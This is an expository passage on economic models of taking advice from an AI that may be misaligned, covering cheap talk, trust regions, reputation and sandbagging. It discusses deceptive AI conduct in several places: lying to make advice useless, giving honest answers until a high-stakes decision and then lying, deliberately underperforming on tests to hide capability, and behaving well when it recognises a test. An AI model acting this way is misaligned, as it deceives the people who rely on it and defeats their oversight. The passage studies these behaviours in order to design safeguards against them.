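- An AI that wants too little says "high" only when θ is above 0.8.
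- The listener sets the budget at 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low".

These two budgets are equally far from 0.5, so each type of AI chooses the one it prefers. The listener's average loss is 0.058, compared with 0.083 if the AI had to disclose its bias, and the AI is also better off without disclosure. The listener can't cancel the exaggeration by adjusting in one direction, so the AI has less reason to be vague.

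Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, find that in many cases both sides do better when the adviser's bias is hidden. Hiding it lets the more biased type of adviser communicate more precisely, and may do the same for the less biased type if the types are biased in different directions.

Disclosure can still be better for the listener when only the size of the bias is uncertain. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have no bias or to want 0.3 too much. In the equilibrium with two messages, an unbiased AI says "high" when θ is above about 0.38, and a biased one when θ is above about 0.08. The biased AI conveys some information, which it couldn't do if the listener knew its bias, but the unbiased AI could have revealed θ exactly to a listener who knew its aims. The listener's average loss is 0.049, compared with 0.042 under disclosure.

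The conflict may also depend on the facts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note in *Leveraging Private Information When Interests Diverge* that either delegation or communication can then be better. They study a manager who chooses among three projects on the advice of a worker. In three equally likely situations, the two agree on the best project, which is A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. In a fourth situation, the manager's payoffs from A, B and C are 120, 80 and 10, while the worker's are 10, 80 and 120.

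If this conflict arises one time in ten, the worker can name the best project honestly whenever the two agree and claim that C is best whenever they don't. The manager should still follow a recommendation of C, because the claim is true three times out of four. The manager's average payoff is then 85, compared with 41 without advice, and full delegation would also give 85. As the conflict becomes more likely, a manager who delegates should narrow the worker's options. Above a probability of 30%, the manager should rule out C, and above 11/23, or about 48%, the manager should allow only A.

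### When the adviser knows much more than one number

In the budget example, a listener who learned which budget the AI wanted could subtract b to find the right one. Real decisions often don't allow this correction. A patient who learns which treatment a biased doctor prefers may still not know which one is best for the patient. Aybas and Callander argue that this substantially changes Crawford and Sobel's result, because the adviser can then make a precise recommendation without revealing everything else it knows.

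In their model, each action leads to an outcome, which the listener wants to be 0 and the adviser wants to be b. The outcome of the current action, the status quo, is worse for the listener than b. Moving further from the status quo lowers the outcome on average, but by an irregular amount. The outcomes follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose future changes don't depend on its past ones. The adviser knows the whole path, while the listener knows only the status quo outcome, the path's average slope and how variable it is.

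Suppose an AI recommends the first setting of a machine that produces the outcome b. The path starts above b and has not reached it before that setting, so every earlier setting is worse for the listener. The listener might consider going a distance d further. If the outcome falls by 1 per unit of distance on average and its variance grows by σ² per unit, the listener's expected loss from doing so is

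(b − d)² + σ²d

Following the recommendation gives the listener a loss of b², which is 0.04 if b is 0.2. If σ² is 0.5, going 0.1 further than the recommendation raises the average loss to 0.06, and no other distance is better than following the advice. If σ² is only 0.1, going 0.1 further lowers the average loss to 0.02, so the listener should overrule the AI. In this version, the listener accepts the recommendation only if b is at most half of σ².

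Aybas and Callander show that the adviser can get its way with larger biases too. A recommendation usually reveals something about the other actions, and in some environments the adviser can choose one that reveals information unfavorable to them. In the equilibrium they identify, the outcome is exactly what the adviser would have chosen with full authority, and the listener accepts the advice knowing this. The equilibrium also passes Farrell's strict neologism test.

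The listener's loss is b², as with delegation, so for a small bias this is better than the vague advice in the simple model. But the bias now affects the decision directly, whereas in the simple model the listener could correct for it on average. This version seems closer to the position of someone who asks an AI for a complicated piece of code or a treatment plan and can't tell what a slightly different one would do. The advice may be detailed and good but still consistently biased towards what the AI wants.

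### How slight the misalignment has to be

These models suggest that a slight misalignment makes an AI's advice less precise, or tilts it slightly, without making it worthless. Whether a misalignment counts as slight depends on how uncertain the listener is. An AI biased toward a figure $10,000 too high can give useful advice when the right figure could be anything from 0 to $1 million. If the listener has already narrowed the figure to a range of $40,000 or less, the bias is at least a quarter of that range and the AI can add nothing. A beginner may therefore get useful advice from an AI that can't help an expert on the same question.

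Small mistakes about the bias do little harm in the budget example. Suppose the listener believes b is 0.04 and interprets the AI's messages accordingly, but b is really 0.12. The AI uses the higher messages more often than the listener expects, and the listener's average loss is 0.022. This is less than the 0.035 the listener would lose if it knew the true bias, because the AI has less reason to be vague with a listener who trusts it. If the AI instead wanted 0.12 too little and the listener's belief were unchanged, the loss would be about 0.023.

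A large underestimate of the bias is much worse. If b were really 1, the AI would send its highest message every time and the listener would set every budget at 0.755. The average loss would be 0.148, nearly twice the loss from ignoring the AI. The case for using a biased adviser therefore depends more on being confident that the bias isn't large than on measuring it exactly.

People can often judge a human adviser's bias from how the adviser is paid. An AI's aims come from training, so its users have no pay arrangement to check. Its bias might also vary from one question to another, so a small bias on past questions is only limited evidence about the next one. An AI also might not blur its advice as the theory predicts. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly reported the exact state plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to recover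 the state.

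## The case for trusting within limits when the adviser may be aligned

A listener who can't rule out a large bias might still think the AI is probably aligned. Dworczak and Smolin work out how much such a listener can use its advice without assuming anything about what a misaligned AI would say.

In their model, the adviser truthfully reports its beliefs with probability α and otherwise may say anything. The listener looks for the way of responding to reports that has the highest guaranteed payoff:

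guaranteed payoff = α × (payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest payoff that any messages could cause)

When α is 0, this is the game of directly opposed interests, where advice is worthless. In models of partial commitment, the adviser is also truthful only some of the time, but the untruthful type usually has known aims, such as pushing the listener's beliefs upwards.

### Jamming a yes-or-no answer

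Take the official who asks whether a policy is good or bad, with each equally likely, and suppose α is only 0.3. A misaligned AI that wants to make the advice useless needs the official to hear "good" equally often about good and bad policies. It can do this by lying 5 times in every 7:

| | "Good" from the aligned AI | "Good" from the misaligned AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good policies | 30 | 20 | 50 |
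| 100 bad policies | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The official's belief then stays at one half after either word. For other values of α, let x be the probability that a misaligned AI lies. The two totals are equal when

α + (1 − α)(1 − x) = (1 − α)x

which gives x = 1/(2(1 − α)). The misaligned AI has to lie more often as α rises, and at α = 1/2 it has to lie every time. Above that it can't jam the advice, because even constant lying leaves the word "good" true with probability α.

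When α is below 1/2, always lying would be a mistake for the AI. At α = 0.3, a report of "good" would then be true only 30% of the time, and an official who knew this could benefit by doing the opposite of what the AI recommended.

### Why more possible answers are harder to jam

Suppose one of a machine's ten parts has failed, with each equally likely, and the AI knows which. An engineer has time to inspect only one part. Without advice, the engineer finds the fault one time in ten. If the engineer inspects the part the AI names, they will find the fault whenever the AI is aligned, which has probability α. At α = 0.2, following the advice at least doubles the engineer's chances, even though the AI is trying to mislead four times out of five.

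The jamming calculation gives the same limit. With K equally likely parts, the AI's answers are uninformative only if each answer is equally likely whichever part has failed. When part 3 has failed, the engineer hears "part 3" with probability at least α, because an aligned AI always says so. For jamming to work, the engineer must also hear "part 3" with probability at least α when any other part has failed. The same holds for all K answers, and their probabilities add up to 1, so jamming requires Kα ≤ 1.

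When α is at most 1/K, the misaligned AI can make the advice uninformative. It names the failed part with probability (1/K − α)/(1 − α) and each of the others with probability (1/K)/(1 − α), so every answer comes up 1/K of the time whichever part failed. With two possible answers, every lie supports the same wrong one, but with ten, the misaligned AI has to divide its lies among nine wrong answers, so each gets less support.

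Dworczak and Smolin call the threshold *minimal viable alignment*. They prove that with N states it lies between 1/N and 1/2 and can take any value in that range. At or below the threshold, a misaligned adviser can make the advice worthless for any decision. Above it, the advice helps with at least some decisions, including every decision in which any change in the listener's beliefs is useful.

The upper limit is 1/2 because the aligned and misaligned advisers have the same information in this model. Truthful reports make some messages more likely in one state than in another. To cancel these differences, the misaligned adviser has to create opposite ones that are α/(1 − α) times as large. Scrambling its information can't make that information stronger, so α/(1 − α) can be at most 1 and α at most 1/2.

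The threshold depends on what the AI knows, so a question with many possible answers can still be easy to jam. If the AI can tell only whether the fault is in the first five parts or the last five, it has just two possible reports, and the threshold is 1/2 again.

A misaligned AI can also benefit from its own uncertainty. Suppose one of three parts is faulty, and the AI's evidence either makes one part 2/3 likely to be the faulty one or clears one completely, with all six findings equally likely. A misaligned AI can then clear part A whenever the evidence points to A, and accuse A whenever the evidence clears it. At α = 1/2, an accusation of A is equally likely to come from evidence that makes A 2/3 likely to be faulty or from evidence that clears it, so the engineer's belief that A is faulty stays at 1/3. The threshold is therefore 1/2, whereas it would be 1/3 if the AI always knew which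 part had failed. Dworczak and Smolin find the same threshold for any number of states in an example where every belief the AI might hold has an equally likely opposite.

### Trust regions

Once α is above the threshold, the listener must still decide how far to follow the advice. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always amounts to a trust region. On a yes-or-no question, the AI reports a probability and the region is an interval around the listener's prior belief. If the report falls inside the interval, the listener takes it at face value and combines it with any information of their own. If it falls outside, the listener acts as if the AI had reported the nearer end of the interval.

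The proof starts from the fact that a misaligned adviser can send any message, so it can trigger any response the listener is prepared to make. The damage it can do depends only on which responses are available, not on which message leads to which response. So the listener might as well match messages to responses in the way that best suits a truthful adviser, as a trust region does. Making more responses available helps if the adviser is aligned and hurts if it is misaligned.

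Extreme beliefs fall outside the region because a truthful adviser seldom holds them, while a misaligned one would claim to hold them if the listener took its claims at face value.

With more than two states, the listener replaces an untrusted report with a belief from the trusted region, choosing the one she would lose the least payoff by acting on if the report were true. The region can also have a complicated shape in this case, and Dworczak and Smolin don't expect anyone to find a general formula for it.

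Dworczak and Smolin also show that this listener, unlike the one in the budget example, gains nothing from commitment. In equilibrium, the misaligned adviser sends only reports outside the region, since these do the most damage, so a report inside the region must come from an aligned adviser and the listener can believe it. The misaligned adviser spreads its lies over the reports outside the region so that Bayesian updating gives each one the same value as the end of the region. A listener who works out what to believe after each report will therefore follow the rule without having committed to it.

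This differs from Crawford and Sobel's result, where a known bias makes every message vague. Here the listener receives moderate reports exactly but can't tell apart extreme ones on the same side.

### A doctor and an AI that reads X-rays

Dworczak and Smolin apply the rule to a doctor who decides whether a patient needs more tests. The doctor has interviewed the patient, and an AI has analysed an X-ray. Half of all patients are sick. The probability of sickness based on either source alone is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two sources are independent given whether the patient is sick. The doctor gets 1 for testing a sick patient or not testing a healthy one, and 0 otherwise.

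For α above 1/2, the lower end of the trust region is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α)

and the upper end is 1 minus this. At α = 0.75 the lower end is (√0.625 − 0.25)/1.5, or about 0.36, so the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64.

We can check the upper end by imagining 1,000 patients. On average, a truthful AI assesses 750 of them and gives about 270 a probability of being sick above 0.64, with a mean of 0.82. A misaligned AI assesses the other 250 and gives a high report to the 125 who are probably healthy, a quarter of whom are sick. About 253 of the 395 patients with high reports are therefore sick, or 64%.

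Suppose the doctor's own information puts the probability of sickness at 0.3 and the AI reports 0.95. If the doctor takes the report at face value, the combined probability is 0.89 and the doctor orders tests. If α is 0.75, the doctor treats the report as 0.64, the combined probability is 0.43, and the doctor orders no tests. If α is 0.9, the doctor treats the report as 0.76, the combined probability is 0.58, and the doctor orders tests. However confident the AI's report is, a doctor who is sure enough of the opposite will overrule it.

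The doctor makes the right decision 75% of the time alone and would do so 83% of the time with an AI known to be truthful. The last two columns of this table show how often the doctor would be right, on average, if a misaligned AI did its worst:

| α | Trust region | Taking every report at face value | Using the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 68.8% | 76.7% |
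| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 82.8% | 82.8% |

At α = 0.75, a doctor who believed everything the AI reported could do worse than one who ignored it. The trust region avoids this, but the guaranteed gain is less than two percentage points. At α = 0.99, the region makes almost no difference to the average, although the doctor still discounts a report of 0.95.

If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the region shifts upwards. The doctor will already test most patients who seem likely to be sick, so a false high report changes little, while a false low one could do more harm. But if the right decision about a sick patient is worth three times as much as the right decision about a healthy one, the region at α = 0.9 moves only from about 0.238–0.762 to 0.244–0.769.

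Dworczak and Smolin note that hospitals mostly use imaging AI in a similar way, as a second reader or to decide which scans are urgent. They also cite evidence that wrong AI suggestions make even experienced radiologists less accurate.

### All or nothing when there are only two actions

The doctor can partly follow the AI's advice because the doctor has other information, so a slightly higher report changes the decision for only a few patients. An official who has no other information and can only adopt or reject a policy doesn't have this option. Dworczak and Smolin show that such a listener should almost always either trust every report or ignore them all.

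The threshold depends on what is at stake on each side. Let G be the average gain from adopting the policies that are worth adopting, and L the average loss from adopting the ones that aren't, with both averages taken over all policies. The listener should trust the adviser if α is above

max(L, G) / (L + G)

In the policy example, adopting a good policy is worth 1 and adopting a bad one is worth −2, so G is 0.5, L is 1 and the threshold is 2/3. At α = 0.8, following the AI guarantees the official an average of at least 0.2 per policy. This is less than the 0.3 in the original example, where the misaligned AI only wanted policies adopted, because a hostile AI also calls good policies bad. At α = 0.6, the official could lose an average of 0.1 per policy by following the AI. Its answers would still be informative, since 0.6 is above the jamming threshold, but the official wouldn't be sure enough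 of them to act on them.

The threshold is lowest, at 1/2, when G and L are equal. If the loss from a bad policy were 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be about 0.95. So when one kind of mistake would be far worse than the other, the official needs to be nearly certain that the AI is aligned. Asking a more detailed question wouldn't help, because the official can still only adopt or reject the policy.

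### Choosing what the AI gets to see

Another way to limit the harm is to control what goes into the advice. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang consider a designer who decides which patients should have a risky treatment. The designer gets 1 for each patient the treatment helps, −1 for each patient treated unnecessarily, and 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Without advice, the designer would treat nobody, because treating everyone would be worth 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 per patient.

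Suppose the designer tells the AI about some attribute that 40% of patients have, and the AI reports how it relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats any group in which the AI reports that at least half the patients need treatment. The designer can't verify the report, but knows that 40% of all patients need treatment and would notice if the report implied a different rate.

- In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI says so. The designer treats them and gets 0.4 per patient.
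- In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody who has it needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the data. The designer treats the wrong 60% and gets −0.6.

Fudenberg and Liang call this pair of outcomes, (−0.6, 0.4), the *trust point*. The *distrust point* is (0, 0), where the designer tells the AI nothing and treats nobody.

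There is also a *hedge point* at about (−0.2, 0.2), where the designer picks an attribute that slightly fewer than 20% of patients have. The AI can then get only this small group treated. The rest make up more than 80% of patients, so if the AI claimed that half of them need treatment, the total would exceed 40% and the designer would know the claim was false.

If the designer gives the best case a weight of α and the worst case a weight of 1 − α, the trust point is worth α − 0.6 and the hedge point is worth 0.4α − 0.2. The designer should therefore tell the AI nothing when α is below 1/2, use the rarer attribute when α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and use the common one when α is above 2/3.

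An attribute that picks out a small group limits the harm because the AI can influence only a few people's treatment. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated unnecessarily. The designer can also use several such attributes, as long as their groups together contain no more than the share of patients the designer is willing to put at risk.

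This cap depends on the designer already having good data. If half of all patients needed treatment, the AI could claim that slightly more than half of the 99% did. The designer could not tell that this was false and would treat almost everyone.

Fudenberg and Liang fix this problem in their 2026 revision by having the designer decide in advance what fraction of patients to treat, so the AI chooses only which patients are treated. In the 40% example, a limit of 40% improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4.

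The designer in the revised version can also restrict how informative the AI's inputs are, and this restriction works best when it is lopsided. Suppose 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment and α is 3/8. If the inputs are unrestricted, the designer does best to ignore the AI. Suppose instead that the designer chooses inputs that can show that a patient is certain to benefit but can never put the chance of benefit below 1/3, and treats 1/6 of patients. In the best case, all of the treated patients benefit, which is worth 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them still benefit, so the loss is 1/18. Weighting these cases by 3/8 and 5/8 gives an average of 1/36, so the AI is worth using even though it is probably misaligned.

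Fudenberg and Liang find that the designer should be most willing to rely on the AI in groups where the treatment helps about half of patients, and least willing where it helps nearly everyone or nearly nobody. If the treatment works for 4/9 of younger adults, 7/10 of middle-aged patients and 1/10 of the oldest, a designer who becomes more worried about the worst case should stop using the AI for the oldest first, then the middle-aged, then the youngest.

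These results may overstate the benefit of using the AI. The best case assumes both that the AI is honest and that the attributes are as informative as possible. An honest AI would provide no benefit if the attributes were useless, so α isn't simply the probability of getting the better outcome.

The two models also differ on what the AI should be told. Fudenberg and Liang's AI needs some information about the patients to help. Dworczak and Smolin's AI already has its own information, and their doctor would never gain by telling it what the interview revealed.

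### Where α would come from

Neither model includes a way to estimate α. Dworczak and Smolin take it as given, and Fudenberg and Liang let the designer decide how much weight to put on the worst case.

The doctor's rule can tolerate some error in α. If the doctor uses the region for α = 0.9, the AI is still worth consulting as long as the true α is above about 0.73. If the true α is 0.6, the doctor might be right only 71.5% of the time, compared with 75% without the AI. Underestimating α is safer. A doctor who uses the region for 0.75 when α is really 0.9 loses less than one percentage point of the guaranteed rate.

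These percentages are averages over an aligned and a misaligned AI, but a hospital that uses one AI for every patient has only one of the two. At α = 0.75, a doctor using the trust region is right about 80% of the time if the AI is aligned, but might be right only 66% of the time if it is not. Seeing more patients doesn't average out this risk, because the AI has the same aims each time. People who care about avoiding the bad outcome, and not just about the average, would want a narrower region.

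An AI's behaviour might help in estimating α, though its assurances about its own aims do not. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that adjusts its advice to what users say they want and already believe. They show that researchers can work out how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even if they can't change the facts, by varying users' stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. This could reveal a steady political slant. It seems less likely to expose an AI that recognises the test and answers honestly until something important is at stake, which is the kind of AI for which a worst-case rule is most useful.

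### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Dworczak and Smolin say that the worst case reflects the listener's inability to rule out any output from a misaligned AI. They don't assume that such an AI would try to make a doctor's decisions as bad as possible, and few people expect it to. Fudenberg and Liang similarly point out that an AI can be misaligned without being malicious or deceptive, for example because its developers trained it on a measurable substitute for what they wanted.

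But this caution wastes useful advice when the listener knows something about the AI's aims. If the only risk is that the AI wants every policy adopted, the official should follow its advice whenever α is above 1/2. At α = 0.6, following it would be worth 0.1 per policy. An official who prepared for the worst case would ignore the AI and gain nothing.

The listener gives up even more when the adviser is only slightly biased. In the budget example, an AI with a known bias of 0.04 could remove 84% of the listener's loss, but it doesn't report truthfully, so it counts as misaligned in Dworczak and Smolin's model. A listener who was certain of facing such an AI would have to set α to 0 and ignore it. Fudenberg and Liang list partial alignment among the questions they leave open.

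Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) are less pessimistic in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They argue that letting an AI handle any problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can be worthwhile even if the AI is noticeably misaligned, because what it gets right may outweigh the difference in aims. Their approach seems better suited to a tool whose faults are familiar. The worst-case rule makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse and nobody can say what a misaligned AI would want.

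### Whether the listener can know how much the AI knows

Dworczak and Smolin's listener must also know how well informed the adviser is. Without knowing this, the doctor couldn't calculate how often a truthful AI would report a probability above 0.64, and so couldn't tell where the region should end.

The threshold of 1/2 also depends on the model's assumption that a misaligned AI knows no more than an aligned one would. Suppose an aligned AI would report "good" for 70% of good policies and 30% of bad ones, while a misaligned AI knows exactly which are which. Truthful reporting then makes a "good" report 40 percentage points more likely for a good policy than for a bad one, and a misaligned AI can create a difference of up to 100 points the other way. It can jam the advice when 0.4α ≤ 1 − α, or α is at most about 0.71. Similarly, if a misaligned AI knew for certain which of the doctor's patients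 were sick, the guaranteed rate at α = 0.75 would fall from 76.7% to 74.9%, slightly below what the doctor could achieve alone.

An AI could get into this position by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests. If an AI can't fake capabilities it lacks, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, a test gives a lower bound on what it knows. But to limit the damage from a misaligned AI, the listener needs an upper bound.

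The listener can't even run the test on a question whose answer nobody can check. A hospital can compare an AI's X-ray reports with what later happened to the patients, but no similar record shows whether a rejected policy would have worked. The listener would have to assume that the AI is about as well informed on these questions as on ones that people can check. A perfectly honest AI could still be overconfident about them, and then the listener shouldn't take its reports at face value even inside the trust region.

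Fudenberg and Liang's cap on harm holds up better, because their worst case already assumes that the AI knows everything about who needs treatment. But the designer could catch the false claim about the 80% only by knowing that 40% of patients need treatment, a figure that came from treating people and seeing what happened.

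## The case that reputation and repeated play make advisers honest

An official who will need advice again can stop listening to an AI that has lied, which gives even a misaligned AI a reason to tell the truth. With one exception, noted below, models of this incentive assume outcome observation, meaning that the listener can check each piece of advice after the decision. In the policy example, the official must also be able to check advice about policies they reject. Advice that can never be checked is a separate problem.

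The advice may affect what the listener later finds out. Camara models an expert whose prediction influences how precisely her audience later observes the truth, and finds that a better initial reputation can make her less credible.

### Building credit and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a listener who can't tell whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. The listener can judge the adviser's reliability only by its conduct, so an enemy may give accurate advice for a while and then exploit the trust it has earned.

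Suppose the official decides on two policies in turn, and the second matters R times as much as the first. The odds and payoffs are as before, with 1 for adopting a good policy and −2 for adopting a bad one. The value of α is 0.8, which is high enough for the official to follow the advice. A hostile AI gains whatever the official loses.

At the second decision the hostile AI has no future to protect, so it lies. It gains 2R if the policy is bad and nothing if the policy is good, an average of R. If the official had already caught it lying, the official would ignore it and it would get nothing. The official's trust is therefore worth R to the hostile AI when it advises on the first policy. Calling a bad policy "good" at that point would gain it 2, and calling a good policy "bad" would save it a loss of 1. This gives three cases:

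- If R is above 2, the AI is honest about the first policy and lies about the second.
- If R is between 1 and 2, it admits that a good first policy is good but also calls a bad one good.
- If R is below 1, it lies about both.

When R is above 2, the official's average payoff from the first policy is 0.5, the same as with an adviser known to be honest. If the hostile AI lied about that policy, the average would be 0.2. But the official learns nothing about the AI from its honest answer, because a friendly AI would have given the same one. So α is still 0.8 when the more important decision comes up, and the hostile AI then lies.

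A hostile AI that starts with less trust can't always be honest at first. If α is 1/2, the official will ignore the second recommendation unless α rises to at least 2/3, and an honest answer raises α only if a hostile AI might have lied. So in equilibrium, when R is above 2, the hostile AI lies about the first policy half the time. An honest answer is then twice as likely to come from a friendly AI as from a hostile one, which raises α to 2/3.

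A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help. If the official faces a long series of equally important policies, with α again at 0.8, the hostile AI lies the first time it sees a bad one. It gains nothing from being believed while it tells the truth, so it has no reason to wait unless a bigger decision is coming. Suppose ten policies of equal importance come first and an eleventh matters S times as much. Each honest answer lowers the hostile AI's payoff by 1/2 on average, because half the policies are good and the official adopts them. At the first decision it can gain 2 by lying, or wait through nine more small decisions for a payoff of S − 4.5. If S is above 6.5, it gives ten honest answers and then lies.

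People also tell the truth until the stakes are high and then lie. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), subjects played a twenty-round advice game in which the fifth round counted for several times as much as each of the others. About a quarter of the hostile advisers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Equilibrium theory predicted between 7.5% and 18%, depending on the version of the game. This tactic earned more than any other the subjects used, because most listeners who hadn't yet seen a lie were not cautious in the fifth round.

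People often start a new adviser on small decisions. With a hostile adviser, this may only postpone the lie until it does more damage. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that advice can stay honest when the stakes start small and grow, but in their model the listener, not the adviser, has hidden aims. A biased listener acts as the adviser would like while the stakes are low, to keep getting accurate information for the larger decisions.

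An AI that only wants its policies adopted is easier to keep honest than a hostile one. It gains 1 by calling a bad first policy "good" but loses R, so it is honest about the first policy whenever R is above 1. It also benefits when the official believes its true reports, because the official then adopts the good policies. This gives it a reason, which a hostile AI lacks, to stay honest over a long series of equally important decisions.

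### Lies that look like mistakes

In these examples the AI always knows whether a policy is good, so one wrong answer proves that it lied. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial gurus. An honest adviser is then sometimes wrong too, so a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

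Suppose the AI's evidence is right three times out of four, a friendly AI reports it truthfully, and a hostile AI always reports the opposite. The friendly AI is then wrong a quarter of the time and the hostile AI three-quarters of the time. One wrong answer lowers α from 0.8 to about 0.57, and one right answer brings it back to 0.8. If the hostile AI lies only half the time, a wrong answer lowers α only to 2/3. So noisy evidence reduces the trust a hostile AI loses with each lie, and a friendly AI can lose the official's trust through bad luck.

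### Why a good adviser may stop telling the truth

Sobel's model and Benabou and Laroque's model both assume that the good adviser is always honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, lets the good adviser choose what to say and finds that concern for its reputation can make it lie.

In his model, the listener makes two decisions. We can think of each as choosing how much to spend on a policy, from 0 to 1, where the best amount is 1 if the policy works and 0 if it fails. The policy is equally likely to work or fail. The listener's loss is the squared error, so it does best to spend an amount equal to the probability that the policy works. The adviser's evidence is right with probability γ. The adviser is good, meaning it has the listener's aims, with probability λ. This probability is called the adviser's *reputation*, and it is the same as the alignment probability. A bad adviser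 always wants as much spending as possible. After each decision, everyone learns whether the policy works.

At the second decision, reputation no longer matters. The good adviser reports its evidence and the bad one always says "works" (message 1, in Morris's notation). If the policy does work, the listener hears this message with probability λγ + (1 − λ). If it fails, the probability is λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ). These add up to 2 − λ, so after message 1 the listener spends

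(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

After "fails", the listener knows that the adviser is good and spends 1 − γ. If γ is 0.75, this is 0.25, while spending after "works" depends on reputation:

| Reputation λ | Spending after "works" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

At the first decision, both types of adviser want a good reputation because it will give them more influence over the second. The good adviser wants that influence only so that the listener will act on accurate advice.

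Suppose the good adviser reports its evidence honestly at the first decision too. The bad adviser must then say "works" more often than the good one. If it didn't, saying "works" would not hurt its reputation, and it would say it every time. If the two decisions matter equally to the bad adviser, it does say "works" every time in this example. Starting from a reputation of 0.8, the results are:

| Message | What happens | New reputation |
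|---|---|---|
| "Fails" | Either | 1 |
| "Works" | The policy works | 0.75 |
| "Works" | The policy fails | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the adviser loses reputation despite being right, because even a true message can be evidence of a bad adviser. When a policy works, the good adviser says so only 75% of the time, since its evidence is sometimes misleading, while the bad adviser says so 100% of the time.

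Suppose the good adviser finds evidence that the first policy works. If it says "fails", the listener spends 0.25 instead of 0.67, which adds about 0.243 to the expected loss on the first decision. The lie also raises the adviser's reputation to 1, which reduces the expected loss on the second decision by about 0.0072. Lying is therefore worthwhile if the second decision is more than about 34 times as important as the first. With a starting reputation of 0.5, the threshold is about 12 times.

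Once the good adviser starts to lie, the effect reinforces itself. "Fails" becomes less informative, so the listener reacts to it less and saying it falsely does less harm. The bad adviser also has less reason to say "works", because doing so would damage its reputation more.

Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough to the good adviser, the first-period advice conveys no information. The good adviser then wants so strongly to look different from the bad one that it will say "works" only if this barely hurts its reputation, which requires the bad adviser to say it hardly more often. But in that case the listener would believe the message and sending it would barely hurt the bad adviser's reputation, so the bad adviser would send it every time. This contradiction means that no informative equilibrium exists, and the listener can't tell the two advisers apart by their first-period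 advice.

An aligned AI could face this problem if it had good evidence that some safety check on AI systems was unnecessary. A misaligned AI would want people to drop the check whatever the evidence, so an AI that recommended dropping it would look less trustworthy, even if the check later turned out to be unnecessary. If the aligned AI expected to advise on many important questions later, it might recommend keeping the check anyway, and people who understood this would learn nothing from the recommendation.

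Whether the listener should keep track of the adviser's reputation depends on three effects:

- The *discipline effect* is that a bad adviser may tell the truth at the first decision to protect its reputation.
- The *sorting effect* is that the listener learns something about the adviser's type before the second decision.
- The *political correctness effect* is that a good adviser may lie at the first decision.

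Morris shows that any of these effects can dominate. In the example with λ at 0.8, there is no discipline effect because the bad adviser still always says "works". If the good adviser is honest, sorting reduces the listener's expected loss on the second decision by only about 1%. If the advice becomes babbling, there is no sorting either, and the expected loss on the first decision rises by 20%.

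Advice is certain to break down completely only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, which is also when the listener loses least from the breakdown. But most questions people ask an AI matter little compared with everything they will ask it later. Morris also studies an endless series of decisions, and in the equilibria he considers, where a better reputation is always worth more, the adviser babbles whenever the current decision is unimportant enough.

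The result depends on what kind of bad adviser the listener fears. If the bad adviser wants the opposite of what the listener wants, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth doesn't damage the good adviser's reputation, so the good adviser can always be honest. The same is true if there are two kinds of bad adviser with opposite biases, although messages then tend to cluster in the middle when there are more than two possible findings. Morris also notes that an adviser that dislikes lying for its own sake would be more likely to separate itself from a bad one.

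Reputation would also support honesty if the adviser could prove afterwards what evidence it had, because the listener could then punish any false report. This may be easier with an AI than with a human expert, since a developer can store the documents and data the AI used. It would be harder to show what the AI concluded from them.

### Wanting to look competent

An adviser may also care about seeming well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, study an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants only to appear capable. The listener compares the advice with what happened and updates a belief about the expert's ability.

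Suppose 90% of projects succeed. An able expert's evidence is always right, and an unable expert's is right half the time. The expert doesn't know which kind she is, and both are equally likely, so her evidence is right 75% of the time. If it points to failure, the project still has a 75% chance of success. A listener who took her answer at face value would raise the probability that she is able from 1/2 to 2/3 if she turned out to be right, and lower it to 0 if she turned out to be wrong. To look able, she therefore says "success" whatever her evidence shows, and the listener can't learn when it points to failure.

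In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model, the expert's evidence varies continuously in strength. They prove that she effectively sends at most two messages, no matter how many are available. She can credibly say whether her evidence points up or down, but not how strongly. In some cases she conveys nothing. This resembles Crawford and Sobel's coarse advice, although here the expert isn't trying to influence the decision. It suggests that an AI trained only to appear accurate could give poor advice even if it isn't biased toward any action.

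When an adviser speaks repeatedly about the same question, trying to look unbiased can conflict with trying to look competent. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) considers an adviser whose evidence accumulates over several rounds. The adviser may be biased if it never changes its recommendation, but changing it may mean that it knew little at first. Unlike in the other models in this section, the listener doesn't learn the right answer until the game is over.

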